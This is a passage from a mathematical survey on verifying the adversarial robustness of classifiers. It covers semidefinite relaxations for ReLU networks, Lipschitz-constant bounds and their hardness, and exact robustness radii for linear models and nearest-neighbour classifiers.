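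Both programs are looser than the maximum-cut program on cut networks. An edge between two nodes whose vectors are at an angle θ contributes sin(θ/2) to both programs' bounds but only sin²(θ/2) to the maximum-cut bound. The square comes from the identity |x_i − x_j| = (x_i − x_j)² for inputs that are 0 or 1, which a general ReLU verifier does not use. The table compares the bounds for complete graphs on the unit box.

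| Nodes | True maximum | Maximum-cut program | Gradient and activation programs | Triangle linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.60 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.90 | 6 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 33.5 | 45 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 3,518 | 4,950 |

For three nodes, the value of the two ReLU programs is exactly 3√3/2, attained by three vectors at 120° to each other. Adding the triangle constraints to the activation program does not improve this value, because the solution already satisfies them. If the two vectors of an edge are at angle θ, a random hyperplane cuts that edge with probability θ/π. Since sin(θ/2) is at most θ/2, the two programs overestimate the maximum of a cut network by a factor of at most π/2.

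Raghunathan and colleagues also compare the activation program with the triangle linear program on random networks with d inputs between −1 and 1, m hidden units, hidden-layer weights of 1 or −1, and output weights of 1. The linear program returns at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite program returns at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound grows at least in proportion to √d. The semidefinite bound is never below the true maximum, so the linear program overestimates the true maximum by at least that ratio. These networks also meet the four conditions, so the semidefinite bound is within a factor of 1.783 of the true maximum.

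### How the guarantee breaks

A bound with a proven approximation factor can still be too loose to prove that the output stays below a threshold. The triangle graph's network has a maximum of 2 on the unit box, so its output stays below 2.1, but a bound of 9/4 cannot prove this. With 2.1 subtracted from the output, the network's true radius at the midpoint is 0.525, which is larger than the box's half-width of 0.5, while the certified radius is 0.467, which is smaller. Moving the threshold inside a final ReLU again leaves no finite factor, because the true maximum is then 0 and the bound is 0.15.

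The position of the box matters even more. Take any graph with n nodes and the network

h(x) = the sum over the nodes v of ReLU(x_v − the sum of x_w over the neighbours w of v).

The network has one hidden layer, no biases and output weights of 1. When the inputs lie between −1 and 1, it meets the four conditions, so the factor of 1.783 applies. When they lie between 0 and 1, its maximum output is the size of the graph's largest independent set, a set of nodes with no edges between them. The output is convex, so some input of zeros and ones attains the maximum. At such an input, the unit for v outputs 1 if v's input is 1 and its neighbours' inputs are all 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. The nodes whose units output 1 therefore form an independent set. Setting the inputs to 1 for the nodes of a largest independent set, and to 0 for the rest, makes the unit for every node in that set output 1.

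For the path 1–2–3, the input (1, 0, 1) gives 2, the size of the largest independent set, while (1, 1, 1) gives 0. David Zuckerman proved in 2007 that approximating the largest independent set within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for every ε > 0. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can do much better on this box than always answering n, which is within a factor of n of the truth. The proof of the approximation factor for the first box replaced x with −x. That step fails for the second box because moving its centre to the origin gives each unit a bias of (1 − the number of neighbours)/2, so x and −x no longer produce the same absolute values.

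Both ReLU programs can give loose bounds even for a single unit with a bias. The unit ReLU(x − 2) outputs 0 for every x between −1 and 1. The activation program returns 1/8, and the gradient program returns 1 because it allows the slope to be 1 everywhere. Interval bounds give the correct answer here, so a verifier should compute them as well.

Negative output weights cause a different problem because they turn part of the maximisation into a minimisation, and the relaxation can then set that part to zero. For the earlier three-node network K·f(x) − c with edge weights 1, −3 and −3, starting from x = 0 with c = 1, the true ℓ∞ radius is 1, but the triangle linear program certifies only 1/(2K + 1). The activation program can choose input vectors orthogonal to e, so every input has value 0. It can assign opposite vectors to the two nodes joined by the positive edge and the zero vector to the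 third. The positive edge then still contributes 2t in a ball of radius t, and the negative edges contribute nothing. The activation program therefore certifies no larger radius than the linear program.

Unless P = NP, no other polynomial-time method can avoid such failures on all networks with mixed-sign output weights, because Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network's output is ever positive is NP-complete. This matters for ordinary classifiers because their training doesn't keep the output weights of the margin between two classes nonnegative.

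### Measured tightness and cost

For trained networks, the evidence is therefore experimental. Raghunathan and colleagues tested the activation program on three networks for handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.1. Two of the networks have one hidden layer of 500 units. One of these was trained for the gradient program and the other for a linear-programming bound. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was trained only against attacks. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify. The first row gives the share for which an attack fooled the network, and no sound verifier can have a lower failure rate than this.

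| Method | Trained for the gradient program | Trained for a linear program | Trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Activation program | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient program | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The activation program gave the best certificate for every network, including the two whose training targeted another bound. The remaining gap between certificates and attacks is largest on the network trained against attacks, and may be partly due to weak attacks. The average margin after the attack was 1.2 on the images the program failed to certify and 4.5 on those it certified, so a stronger attack might fool the network on some of the uncertified images. The program also relies on constraints built from interval bounds for the hidden layers. Without these constraints, it left more than 90% of the images uncertified.

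This precision takes a lot of computing time. One image took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the linear program, so 1,000 images would take about 17 days on one such machine.

The gradient program takes much less computation per image because it depends only on the weights. Each pair of classes needs one program, which took about 10 minutes to solve, or around 8 hours for a ten-class model. After that, certifying an image only requires running the network on it. Raghunathan and colleagues also used the program's dual to include the bound in training. Their network misclassified 4.2% of ordinary test images, and no attack of size 0.1 can push its error above 35%. They found the bound usually too loose to be useful on networks trained in other ways.

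### Factors on the radius of quadratic classifiers

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* proves an approximation factor directly for the ℓ∞ robustness radius of classifiers that output the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Its polynomial-time algorithm, based on convex relaxation, either finds an adversarial example within distance γδ or rules one out within δ, where γ grows like √(log n) for n input variables.

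The square root appears because, in a quadratic with no linear terms, multiplying a change to the input by √a multiplies its effect on the output by a. A relaxation that overestimates the largest effect by a factor a underestimates the radius by only √a. For a positive semidefinite quadratic, Nesterov's factor of π/2 on the output becomes a factor of about 1.25 on the radius. The output of a ReLU network without biases grows in proportion to the input, so a relaxation that overestimates the output by a factor a underestimates the radius by the same factor.

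The paper's hardness results suggest that γ cannot be much smaller for general quadratics. They show that learning a robust quadratic classifier from examples is NP-hard if γ grows more slowly than the square root of the hardness factor for quadratic programming over signs. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the paper gives a semidefinite attack and compares it with a standard gradient attack on handwritten digits. The cut networks with K copies rule out a constant γ for all such networks unless P = NP.

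### When the relaxation is exact

A relaxation can be exact on particular instances even if it has no useful approximation factor in general. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studies when this happens for the activation program with ℓ₂ distances. The theorems concern the smallest change that brings the last hidden layer within a distance ρ of a chosen target, whereas the usual problem is to find the smallest change that alters the answer.

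Zhang determines exactly when the relaxation is exact for a single unit. For an input of −1 and a target output of 1, it is exact if the allowed output error ρ is below 1/2 or at least 1, and loose in between. At ρ = 0.75, the unit must output at least 0.25, so the input must move by 1.25, but the relaxation gives about 1.15.

For one hidden layer without biases, the relaxation is exact if the starting point already meets the target, or if ρ is small enough compared with the smallest target activation and the starting point is not too far away. These conditions also depend on how close the rows of the weight matrix are to being linearly dependent.

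This variant approaches the usual problem as ρ goes to infinity, but the second condition rules out that limit. For finite ρ, the target region lies inside the region where the network's answer changes, so reaching it takes at least as large a change to the input as changing the answer does. An exact solution of the variant therefore gives an adversarial example and an upper bound on the radius, but not a certificate of robustness. In Zhang's experiments, the relaxation of the usual problem was generally loose.

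The relaxation also tends to become inexact as depth increases, even when the added layer doesn't change the function. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x)) equals ReLU(x), so with input −1, target 1 and ρ = 0.25, the true distance is 1.75 for both networks. The relaxation gives exactly 1.75 for ReLU(x) but about 1.69 for ReLU(ReLU(x)), because the vector for the inner unit can point away from e in the deeper network.

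Zhang tested this on 1,000 instances for each depth of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. Over a wide range of ρ, the relaxation was exact on every instance with one layer and on none with two or more. A custom algorithm took 15 to 60 minutes per instance. A general-purpose solver took 5 to 20 minutes per instance on a smaller network, with three layers of 50 units and images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

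## Bounding the radius through the Lipschitz constant

The gradient program bounds a network's output by the largest gradient it could have inside a ball. Many other verifiers rest on the same idea, since a limit on how fast the output can change also limits how soon the answer can change. The Lipschitz constant of a network F, in a given norm, is the smallest number L such that

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖

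for every pair of inputs x and y. This is the global constant. The local constant over a ball considers only pairs inside the ball, so it is never larger.

For a ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant L over a region is the largest gradient norm of any linear piece that overlaps the region. This is because a straight line from x to y can cross several pieces, and the output changes along it no faster than on the steepest one. As in bound propagation, the norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries for ℓ∞ changes, its Euclidean length for ℓ₂ changes and its largest absolute entry for ℓ₁ changes.

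### Margin divided by slope

Suppose F(x₀) = −μ with a margin μ > 0. A change of size t raises the output by at most L·t, so the output cannot become positive while t ≤ μ/L. Hence

robustness radius ≥ μ/L.

If L is the local Lipschitz constant over a ball of radius e, the argument holds only inside that ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of e and μ/L.

The network |x₁ − x₂| − 1 has gradients (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 2. Its margin at the origin is 1, which certifies a radius of 1/2, equal to the true radius. The certified radius is usually smaller than the true radius. For example, the one-input network 10·ReLU(x − 1) − 1 also has a margin of 1 at x = 0, but its global constant is 10, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. The true radius is 1.1. The local constant gives a better bound because the network is flat up to x = 1. Over the ball of radius 1,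 the local constant is 0, which certifies a radius of 1.

Local constants do not always help. Consider

F(x) = ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(−x) − 1, starting from x = 0.

Moving right from 0 raises the output with slope 1, and the answer changes just past x = 1. Moving left lowers the output with slope 10. The exact local Lipschitz constant is 10 over every ball around 0, which gives a certificate of 0.1, while the true radius is 1. Replacing 10 with a larger slope makes the ratio between the two as large as we like. The Lipschitz constant does not depend on whether a steep slope leads towards the decision boundary or away from it, so even computing it exactly guarantees no approximation factor for the radius. Interval bounds certify the full radius of 1 in this example.

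### Fast upper bounds on the constant

Only an upper bound on L gives a valid certificate. The simplest upper bound is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. Fast-Lip, the second algorithm of Weng and colleagues, gives a tighter one. Like Fast-Lin, it first bounds the input of every hidden unit over the ball, which shows that some units are always active and others always inactive. It then works backwards from the output, giving always-active units the slope 1, always-inactive units the slope 0 and every other unit any slope between 0 and 1. This yields a range for each entry of the gradient, and the largest absolute values in these ranges bound the gradient's norm.

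The cut network of a triangle graph, with 1 subtracted from its output, has a margin of 1 at the midpoint of the unit box. When the three inputs differ, the gradient is 2 for the largest, 0 for the middle one and −2 for the smallest, so the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm is 4.

| Method | Bound on the constant | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Exact constant | 4 | 0.250 |
| Gradient program | 5.20 | 0.192 |
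| Fast-Lip | 6 | 0.167 |
| Product of layer norms | 12 | 0.083 |

Fast-Lip bounds each entry of the gradient separately, so it allows all three to have size 2 at once. It gives the same certificate as the triangle linear program, and the product of norms does no better than interval bounds.

### Counting an independent set with slopes

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network within a factor of order d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0. The proof builds a network whose ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is the size of a graph's largest independent set.

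The network has one input per node and two hidden layers. The first layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1:

z_i = ReLU(x_i + 1) − ReLU(x_i − 1) − 1.

An input near 1 puts the node in the set, and an input near −1 leaves it out. The second layer has one unit per node. If node i has d_i neighbours, its unit computes

ReLU(z_i − (the sum of z_j over the neighbours j) − (d_i + 1 − ε))

for a small ε, and enters the output with weight 1/(d_i + 1).

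The unit sums d_i + 1 terms, each at most 1, so it is active only if every term exceeds 1 − ε. This requires x_i to be close to 1 and every neighbour's input to be close to −1. Two neighbouring nodes therefore cannot both have active units, so the nodes with active units always form an independent set.

An active unit's gradient has d_i + 1 entries of size at most 1, and the output weight scales the sum of their sizes down to at most 1. The ℓ1 norm of the network's gradient is therefore at most the number of active units. It reaches this bound when the inputs are just below 1 for the nodes in the set and just above −1 for the others. The network's partial derivatives are then positive for nodes in the set and negative for their neighbours, so the contributions of different units never cancel.

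For the path 1–2–3 with ε = 0.2 and the input (0.95, −0.95, 0.95), the units for nodes 1 and 3 each receive 0.95 + 0.95 − 1.8 = 0.1 and are active. Their contributions to the gradient, (1/2, −1/2, 0) and (0, −1/2, 1/2), add up to (1/2, −1, 1/2). The absolute values of its entries sum to 2, the size of the largest independent set. At (−0.95, 0.95, −0.95), only the middle unit is active, and the absolute values sum to 1.

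For ℓ₁ changes, the Lipschitz constant is the largest single entry of the gradient, so the construction has to combine the slopes in a single input. Jordan and Dimakis add an input that feeds every second-layer unit, with a weight of d_i + 1 for node i, and halve the output weights. The slope in the new input is then half the number of active units.

Jordan and Dimakis describe d as the size of the network's encoding, but their proof gives a factor in terms of the number of inputs. That factor is roughly the square root of the number of weights, because the number of weights grows with the number of edges and the hard graphs must have many edges. A graph with n nodes and an average of D neighbours per node always has an independent set of at least n/(D + 1) nodes, so the largest set can be tiny only if D is close to n. The theorem also assumes more than necessary, since Zuckerman's theorem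 on independent sets needs only P ≠ NP.

### LipMIP and the errors of other estimators

Jordan and Dimakis also gave the first method that computes the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ constants exactly, called LipMIP. It encodes the network and its gradient computation as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The running time is exponential in the worst case, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

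Standard software can compute the gradient of a ReLU network incorrectly. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Standard software assigns ReLU the slope 0 at 0, so it computes a slope of 2 for this function at that point. Jordan and Dimakis proved that such errors cannot occur in networks where the boundaries between units being active and inactive cross one another in a generic way, which covers all networks except a set of measure zero.

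In 2020, exact Lipschitz constants were used to measure the error of other estimators. One test compared estimates over ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1, using small networks with three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens. The other compared them over the whole unit box, using networks with ten inputs trained on synthetic data.

| Method | Error on digit networks | Error on synthetic data |
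|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | +388% |
| Product of layer norms | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER estimates the Lipschitz constant by applying extreme value statistics to sampled gradients, and the estimate can be too high or too low. An underestimate is dangerous because a constant that is 37% too low gives a supposed certificate 1.6 times as large as the exact constant allows. Fast-Lip overestimates the constant on the digit networks, which shrinks the certified radius by about 39% but keeps it valid. Fast-Lip took about 2 milliseconds and LipMIP over a minute on average.

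On synthetic data, the estimators' absolute errors grew during training. Adversarial training lowered the true Lipschitz constant more than any other method tried, while penalising large weights raised it compared with no penalty. Both findings come from a single small architecture.

### A constant factor for a different quantity

Two years later, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates an ℓ∞ constant within a factor of 1.783. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because the algorithm approximates a different quantity and applies to networks of a different depth.

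This quantity, called the formal Lipschitz constant, is the largest gradient norm over all activation patterns, whether or not any input produces them. Because these include every pattern that inputs do produce, it is an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant and gives valid robustness certificates. It does not depend on the bias terms, which help determine which patterns can occur.

The guarantee covers networks with one hidden layer. With u_i again standing for a unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight, the formal ℓ∞ constant is the largest ℓ₁ norm of a sum of some of the u_i, which equals

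the maximum, over all sign vectors s, of the sum of ReLU(u_i·s).

Grothendieck's inequality applied to this problem when the network had no biases and its output weights were nonnegative. Wang and colleagues need neither condition, because the formal constant ignores biases and absorbs the output weights into the u_i. Their semidefinite program is essentially the gradient program.

For ℓ₂ changes, Nesterov's bound gives a factor of √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. These factors are probably the best possible. Beating √(π/2) is NP-hard for the underlying matrix problem, and beating Grothendieck's constant is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. For ℓ₁ changes, the formal constant is easy to compute exactly. Each input has two totals, the sum of the positive entries of the u_i and the sum of the negative ones, and the constant is the largest of all these totals in absolute value.

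The signs of the output weights affect how far the formal constant can exceed the true one. If no output weight is negative, the formal and true global ℓ∞ constants are equal. The maximum over s uses the units with u_i·s > 0, and an input far enough from the origin in the direction s activates exactly those units, whatever their biases. The factor of 1.783 therefore also holds for the true constant in this case.

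With mixed signs, the formal constant can exceed the true one by any factor. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) outputs 0 everywhere, so its true constant is 0, but its formal constant is 1 because the formal version allows one unit to be active without the other. In the independent-set network for a complete graph with 100 nodes, the largest independent set has one node, so the true constant is 1. The formal constant allows all 100 second-layer units to be active at once. Each input then gets a slope of 1/100 from its own unit and −1/100 from each of the other 99, which adds up to −0.98, and the absolute slopes of the 100 inputs sum to 98. Even computing the formal constant exactly would therefore give almost no information about this graph's independent sets.

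Wang and colleagues tested their method, GeoLIP, on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They compared its bounds with the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs, which can only underestimate the true constant.

| Hidden layers | GeoLIP | Random inputs | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 16 units | 185 | 175 | 579 |
| One, 256 units | 425 | 307 | 2,697 |
| Seven, 64 units each | 8,327 | 1,131 | 82 million |

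On the smallest network, they also tried every activation pattern and found a formal constant of 175.24, the same value that sampling produced. The formal constant therefore equals the true one there, and GeoLIP's bound is about 6% too high. On the deep network, the bound is at most 7.4 times the true constant, and the ratio could be smaller because sampling may miss the steepest regions. They state no approximation factor for networks with more than one hidden layer.

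### Why the second hidden layer matters

For the true constant, depth makes a sharp difference. With one hidden layer of n units, a simple method always comes within a factor of 2n + 1. Each unit switches along a flat boundary, and crossing it changes the gradient by a fixed vector, the jump. If several units share a boundary, add their jumps together. Let g be the gradient at any point off the boundaries. Every other gradient differs from g by some of the jumps, added or subtracted, so

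L ≤ ‖g‖ + the sum of the norms of all the jumps.

This estimate is at most (2n + 1)·L. Every boundary contains points that lie on no other boundary, and at such a point the gradients on the two sides differ by exactly one jump. Both gradients have norm at most L, so the jump has norm at most 2L. The bound follows because there are at most n jumps. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the two jumps cancel and the estimate is correctly 0.

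This argument fails with a second hidden layer, because a unit there may never become active, and deciding whether it does can be NP-hard. Froese and colleagues use this in their paper on zonotope containment, where they pass the output of a network f from the positivity problem through one more unit. The Lipschitz constant of ReLU(f(x)) is 0 if f is never positive and greater than 0 otherwise, so no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant within any finite factor in any ℓ_p norm unless P = NP. This result is stronger than Jordan and Dimakis's theorem for the same number of hidden layers.

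For networks with one hidden layer, the remaining hardness results are for smaller factors. The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of a cut network is twice the graph's maximum cut, so approximating it within any factor below 17/16 is NP-hard. When the output weights have both signs, these arguments leave open whether approximation is hard for factors between 17/16 and 2n + 1.

### Lipschitz constants with few inputs

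When a network has few inputs, enumerating its linear pieces gives the exact Lipschitz constant in about the same time as the output maximum. In the same paper, first released in 2025, Froese and colleagues prove that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of the running time must again grow in proportion to the number of inputs d, even with one hidden layer. Specifically, for every ℓ_p norm, no algorithm computes the constant exactly in time ρ(d)·N^(o(d)) for networks of encoding size N. They also show that computing it exactly is NP-hard for every p, including p = 1, where the formal constant is easy to compute.

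The proof reuses the clique network for k colours, whose sum of spikes reaches T = k + k(k − 1)/2 only at a clique. The new network adds an input y that shifts all the other inputs by T·y, so raising y moves along every spike at once. Each spike contributes a slope of 8T in y on its rising side. If a clique exists, some input lies on the rising sides of all T spikes, and the slope there is 8T². Otherwise, every input misses at least one spike, and every gradient norm is at most 8T² − 8. For k = 10, these values are 24,200 and 24,192. Approximating the constant within 1% would not distinguish them, so the proof rules out only nearly exact algorithms.

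The Lipschitz constant is easier to compute if all the network's weights after the first layer are nonnegative, as in the cut network, which makes the network input-convex. For such networks of any depth, Froese and colleagues compute the ℓ₁ constant in polynomial time and the ℓ∞ constant in time 2^d·poly(N). The possible gradients and their averages form a convex set that a small linear program can describe. The ℓ₁ constant is the largest absolute entry of any gradient in this set, which takes two linear programs per input coordinate to find. The ℓ∞ constant is the largest ℓ₁ norm, which takes one linear program for each of the 2^d sign vectors.

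For input-convex networks with one hidden layer, approximation also takes much less time than enumeration. Froese and colleagues cite a 2018 random sampling algorithm by Shenmaier that, with a probability of at least 63%, finds a value within a fraction ε of the true constant. For d inputs, it takes time (1 + 2/ε)^d, multiplied by a polynomial in d and the number of hidden units. With five inputs and ε = 0.1, the first factor is about 4 million, regardless of the number of hidden units. Their own randomised method first replaces the hidden layer with a smaller one of about d·log d/ε² units that computes nearly the same function, up to a linear term, and then enumerates.

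According to Froese and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found a deterministic algorithm in 2026 whose running time depends on the error ε as (1/ε)^((d−1)/2). They also showed that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of 1/ε must grow in proportion to d.

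## The robustness radius of linear models, nearest-neighbour classifiers and tree ensembles

The robustness radius of a linear model is easy to compute because it equals the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, which for most networks is only a lower bound on the radius. The radius is also easy to compute for nearest-neighbour classifiers that use Euclidean distance. For ensembles of decision trees, the problem is as hard as for ReLU networks once the trees have two levels of splits. For several other models, the radius is NP-hard to compute exactly, but a fast algorithm can approximate it to any desired accuracy.

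### Linear models

Let F(x) = w·x + b, with F(x₀) ≤ 0. A change δ raises the output by w·δ. Over all changes of size t, the largest increase is t·‖w‖*, where the dual norm ‖w‖* is the same gradient norm as in the Lipschitz bounds. The answer changes as soon as this increase exceeds the margin |F(x₀)|, so

R = |w·x₀ + b| / ‖w‖*.

For w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the margin at the origin is 5.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Radius | Nearest boundary point |
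|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | 5 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 5/7 | (5/7, 5/7) |
| ℓ₁ | 4 | 5/4 | (0, 5/4) |

With many inputs, the radius can differ greatly between norms. If 784 pixels all have weight 1 and the margin is 10, the radius is 10 in ℓ₁, about 0.36 in ℓ₂ and about 0.013 in ℓ∞.

The formula also explains a result from Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph's *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015). They trained two linear models to tell handwritten twos from sixes, penalizing the absolute size of the weights in one and their squares in the other. Both misclassified 1.5% of test images, but the first was much easier to fool. An absolute penalty concentrates the weight on a few pixels, so small changes to those pixels have a large effect.

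Limiting the input range complicates the formula only slightly. If both inputs in the example must stay between 0 and 1, the ℓ₁ attacker can raise x₂ only to 1, which adds 4, and must then raise x₁ to 1/3 to add the remaining 1. The radius grows from 5/4 to 4/3. In general, the attacker changes the inputs in order of weight, largest first, so sorting them by weight is enough to find the radius.

With several classes, class j has the score w_j·x + b_j. The radius at x₀ is the minimum of [(w_c·x₀ + b_c) − (w_j·x₀ + b_j)] / ‖w_j − w_c‖* over all classes j other than the chosen class c. The class with the second-highest score is not always the closest. Suppose the scores are 5 for the chosen class, 3x₁ + 4x₂ for the second class and 3 − x₁ for the third. At the origin the third class has the second-highest score, but reaching it takes an ℓ₂ change of 2, while reaching the second class takes a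 change of only 1.

### Yes/no inputs with different costs

Suppose each input is 0 or 1 and the attacker pays to flip it. If all flips cost the same, the attacker does best by flipping the inputs with the largest effects first. If the costs differ, the problem becomes a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. For example, let the margin be 9.5 and let three flips have these effects and costs:

| Flip | Effect on the output | Cost |
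|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 | 0.9 |
| C | 5 | 0.9 |

Flip A has the best ratio of effect to cost, but starting with it leads to a total cost of 1.9, whereas flipping B and C costs 1.8.

The radius R is still easy to approximate. Given d inputs and an accuracy ε, an algorithm can try each input in turn as the highest-cost flip in the best selection. If that flip costs c, the algorithm discards all flips that cost more and rounds the remaining costs down to multiples of εc/d. This leaves at most about d²/ε possible totals, so a table can record the largest effect available at each one. Rounding lowers the cost of a selection by at most εc, which is at most a fraction ε of the total because the selection includes a flip of cost c. The smallest rounded total that changes the answer is therefore a certified radius between (1 − ε)R and R. This is the standard approximation scheme for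 knapsack, and the same rounding also works for some tree ensembles.

### One nearest neighbour

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled training points and gives each new input x the majority label among the k closest ones. The squared Euclidean distance from x to a training point p is ‖x‖² − 2p·x + ‖p‖². The term ‖x‖² is the same for every p, so when k = 1 the classifier gives x the label of the point with the largest value of p·x − ‖p‖²/2, which is linear in x.

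Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, used this to compute the exact radius in polynomial time. Fix a training point p of another class, and look for the smallest change δ that brings x₀ + δ at least as close to p as to every training point q of the original class. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality:

(p − q)·(x₀ + δ) ≥ (‖p‖² − ‖q‖²)/2.

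Minimising ‖δ‖² under linear inequalities is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Computing the ℓ₂ radius takes one such program for each point p of another class, and the radius is the smallest ‖δ‖ among the solutions.

For example, let x₀ be the origin, with one point of another class at p = (4, 0). If the original class has a single training point, (0, 2), then a point x is at least as close to p as to (0, 2) when 4x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 6. The closest such point to x₀ is (1.2, −0.6), at a distance of about 1.34. Moving straight towards p changes the answer only at a distance of 1.5, so this attack is not optimal. Wang, Liu and colleagues show that the distance it finds can exceed the minimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

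If we add a second point of the original class at (0, −2), the attacker must also satisfy 4x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 6. The closest point that satisfies both constraints is (1.5, 0), where the two boundaries meet, so the radius is 1.5.

A simple lower bound avoids solving any program. To reach p, the attacker must cross the boundary between p and each q, so the change must be at least the distance to the furthest of these boundaries. In the example, both boundaries are at a distance of 1.34, while the true radius is 1.5. The gap can be much larger. With another-class point at (1, 0) and original-class points at (0.98, 0.1) and (0.98, −0.1), the bound is about 0.145 and the radius is 0.74, because the boundaries meet at a sharp angle far from the origin. Placing the points closer together can make the ratio of the radius to the bound as large as desired.

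On real data the simple bound was much better. For 100 handwritten digits, the average ℓ₂ radius was 1.491, while the simple bound gave 1.370 and the straight-line attack gave 1.851. Each digit has about 54,000 training points of other classes, but sorting them by distance and discarding those the bound ruled out left an average of only 2.53 programs per digit.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with a convolutional network, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. On the digits, the nearest-neighbour classifier misclassified 3.41% of ordinary test images and the network 1.07%. Under attack, the nearest-neighbour classifier's error was exactly 27.06%. An attack fooled the network on 81.68% of the images, and the verifier could not certify any. On photographs of clothing, the nearest-neighbour classifier's error was 23.47% on ordinary images and 78.25%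 under attack. An exact radius is therefore of limited use if the model is inaccurate.

### Classes with several linear scores

The argument also covers other models in which a class's score is the largest of several linear functions. The prediction changes exactly when some linear function of a rival class exceeds every linear function of the original class, so solving one convex program per rival function is enough to find the radius. Kantchelian and colleagues tested such a model, with 30 linear functions per class. They cite a proof that evading ensembles of linear classifiers is NP-hard, and used a mixed-integer solver to find the exact radii. With real-valued inputs, however, 30 linear or quadratic programs per image are enough.

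The problem becomes hard to approximate again when the inputs are discrete. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 and the rival's score is 0. Suppose also that the original class has one linear function for each element of a set-cover instance, equal to 1/2 minus the sum of the inputs for the sets that contain that element. The answer then changes exactly when the selected sets form a cover. The smallest number of flips is therefore the size of the smallest cover, so the logarithmic limit on approximating set cover applies here too.

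### More neighbours

With k = 3, the attacker needs two points of another class to be closer than all but one point of the original class. Each choice of the two points and the one exception gives a separate quadratic program. For two classes with 1,000 training points each, there are 1,000 programs for k = 1, about 500 million for k = 3 and about 8 × 10¹³ for k = 5.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem can be solved in time n^(O(k)) for n training points, which is polynomial for every fixed k, but that it is NP-complete when k is part of the input. It is also W[1]-hard, so it is very unlikely that any algorithm avoids having k in the exponent of n.

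Their proof starts from the problem of finding a clique of k nodes in a graph where every node has the same number of neighbours. The attacked input x₀ is the origin, and k training points of one class lie at or very near it. The nodes become training points of the other class, all equally far from the origin, and the points of connected nodes are slightly closer together than those of unconnected nodes. To change the answer of a classifier that uses 2k − 1 neighbours, the attacker must move the input as close to k node points as it is to the origin. This takes the smallest change when the k points are close together, as they are when their nodes form a clique.

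The radii in the two cases differ very little, by about 0.006% for cliques of 10 nodes in a 100-node graph with 50 neighbours per node. The proof therefore rules out only nearly exact algorithms and leaves open whether a constant-factor approximation is possible when k is large.

Wang, Liu and colleagues give a lower bound on the robustness radius of k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, and the time needed to compute it does not depend on k. On a task of distinguishing two digits, the average lower bound fell from 2.268 at k = 1 to 2.183 at k = 9, while the size of their best attack rose from 2.494 to 3.786. The ratio between the two grew from 1.1 to 1.7, but the true radius could be anywhere between them.

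### Changing how the classifier measures distance

The norm used to choose neighbours can differ from the norm used to measure the attack. If the classifier uses Euclidean distance, the conditions on the perturbation δ are linear for every attack norm, so the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ radii can be computed with linear programs instead of quadratic ones.

If the classifier chooses neighbours by ℓ₁ distance, the squares no longer cancel. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the ℓ₁ radius is NP-complete even with k = 1 and one training point per class. To see why, suppose the rival's point has coordinate g_j and the original class's point has h_j, which lies between the starting value 0 and g_j. Raising the input y_j from 0 to h_j doesn't change the difference between the two distances. Raising it from h_j to g_j favours the rival, and raising it further has no effect. Each input is an item with a weight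 and a value, and choosing the best ones is a knapsack problem. With one point per class, at most one item is worth taking in part, so rounding the weights again approximates the radius within any factor above 1.

With more training points, even a constant factor is out of reach. Take a set-cover instance, and let f_i be the number of sets that contain element i. The starting point is the origin. The rival class has one training point g, with a coordinate of 1 for each set and 0 for each element. The original class has one training point h_i per element, which equals g except in two places:

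- its coordinates for the sets that contain element i are 1 − s, for a small number s;
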